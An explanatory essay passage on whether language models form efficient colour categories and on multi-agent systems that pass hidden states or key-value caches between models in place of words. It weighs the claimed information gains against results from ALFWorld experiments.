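Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini did better because it was more able to learn from many examples in a prompt. The prompt for a 14-word vocabulary contained 84 examples. All four models are now old, so the differences between them may have little bearing on current models.

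The researchers conclude that the models share a human-like tendency towards efficient categories and weren't just imitating their training data. Because the words were invented, the models couldn't have copied English labels, but they could have used other knowledge about colour. Their training data includes many colour codes, and three numbers between 0 and 1 look like one. The researchers also tested Gemini on pictures of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, which have no familiar names. Its categories became more compact over the generations, but the researchers didn't measure their efficiency. Every model had to choose from a fixed list of words, so these experiments concern how categories form once labels exist.

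### Sending hidden states instead of words

Language models can also communicate without labels. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, and uses it to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When two models cooperate by exchanging text, the receiver has to turn each token back into a list of numbers.

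Several research groups have removed this step and pass the numbers directly. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 works on this idea published up to July 2026. The systems send three main kinds of content:

- Some send a blend of the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, weighted by the probability of each token. This resembles the smooth channel in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment, except that the message remains a blend after training.
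- Some send the hidden states themselves.
- Some send the key-value cache, the stored results that a model uses to refer back to earlier text. The receiver can then continue almost as if it had read that text itself.

Liu argues that words lose most of what a model represents. A token from a vocabulary of size V can convey at most log₂(V) bits, which is 15 bits for about 33,000 tokens and 17 for about 131,000. A hidden state typically has at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, and Liu puts its capacity at more than 40,000 bits. Choosing a single token would therefore reduce the information by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The lost information includes the alternatives to the chosen word and how uncertain the model was.

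The bound on a token is correct, but the comparison greatly exaggerates the loss. The 40,000 bits measure storage, and models usually work about as well when each number is stored in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the capacity. A sound recording of the word "red" also takes up far more space than the written word, but most of the extra data has nothing to do with the colour.

A message also contains many tokens. A plan of 440 tokens can convey up to about 7,000 bits, although the real figure is much lower because text is predictable. A model computes its hidden states from its instructions and the text so far, so a receiver that runs the same model with the same instructions and text can compute the same hidden states. Sending them then saves computation but adds no information. Hidden states can add information when the receiver lacks the sender's instructions or background, but so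 could a longer message in words. Liu accepts that a message of several tokens can carry more information, and that more information isn't necessarily more useful.

### How much the extra capacity helps

A better test is whether the receiver does its job better. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, had one model plan a task and another carry it out in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The planner sent the hidden states from which it had produced its plan. A small additional network, called an adapter, converted them for the receiver, and the researchers trained the adapter and the receiver together. With a version of Qwen 2.5 that has 7 billion parameters, the receiver completed the following shares of its tasks:

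| Message | Tasks in rooms familiar from training | Tasks in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random numbers with the same averages and correlations as hidden states | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Hidden states did better than words, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. A single model trained on written plans came closer, with 67.1% and 64.9%. In new rooms, random numbers with the same general statistics as real hidden states did almost as well, so most of the small gain there may not have come from what the planner communicated. With a Llama model as the receiver, real hidden states had a clearer advantage in new rooms, at 70.9% against 64.9%. On mathematics problems, hidden states scored 36.9%, compared with 34.4% for plans in words and 38.4%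 for the single model trained on written reasoning.

The gain in speed was larger. When Du and colleagues trained the planner to compress its message from roughly 440 hidden states to eight, the time to produce it fell from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. The success rate was then 66.4% in familiar rooms, still higher than with the plan in words, but 60.5% in new rooms, slightly lower than with no message at all. Liu adds that sending hidden states saves time only if converting and transmitting them is faster than writing and reading the text, which may not be true for short texts or slow connections.

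### What sender and receiver have to share

A receiver can use someone else's hidden states only if it can interpret the numbers correctly. In the inverted spectrum case, Bob experiences the grey scale in reverse but still fetches the right cup when Alice asks for the dark one. If Alice could instead send him her experience of a shade of 0.2 directly, he would take it for a shade of 0.8.

Du and colleagues ran a similar test by randomly rotating the planner's hidden states. Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, but success in familiar rooms dropped from 70.5% to 57.9%, which is worse than with no message. In new rooms it dropped only to 63.7%. So the receiver needs the sender's coordinates, or a way to translate them, as well as the pattern of similarities.

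In most of the systems that Liu surveys, both agents are copies of the same model, so they share coordinates from the start. Other systems learn to translate between the agents' coordinates. When Du and colleagues removed the adapter that does this, the receiver completed only about 4% of its tasks. With enough training, even different models could communicate, and a Llama model did slightly better with hidden states from Qwen than with those from another Llama model. Having the same number of dimensions would not have been enough, because two models can store quite different things in lists of the same length.

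Words also helped the receivers learn to interpret hidden states. During training, Du and colleagues replaced varying portions of the hidden states with the tokens of the written plan, and success fell to 33% without this step. The planner's hidden states also came from a model that had learned to predict human text. These experiments therefore show that agents can communicate without exchanging labels, but not that they could have developed their concepts without labels.

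A shared code is especially useful when there are many communicators. Ten different models need 90 adapters if each needs a separate one for every other model it receives messages from, whereas ten people can each learn one language. Researchers are looking for a common format into which every model could translate its hidden states. Such a format would serve some of the purposes of a language while remaining continuous, so agreement on a code lets different minds communicate whether or not the code is discrete. Discreteness makes the code easier to learn from a few examples, protects it against noise and lets people combine signals without the errors adding up. It also allows people to read the messages models exchange. Liu recommends that agents send a short message in words along with their hidden states when people need to check the exchange.
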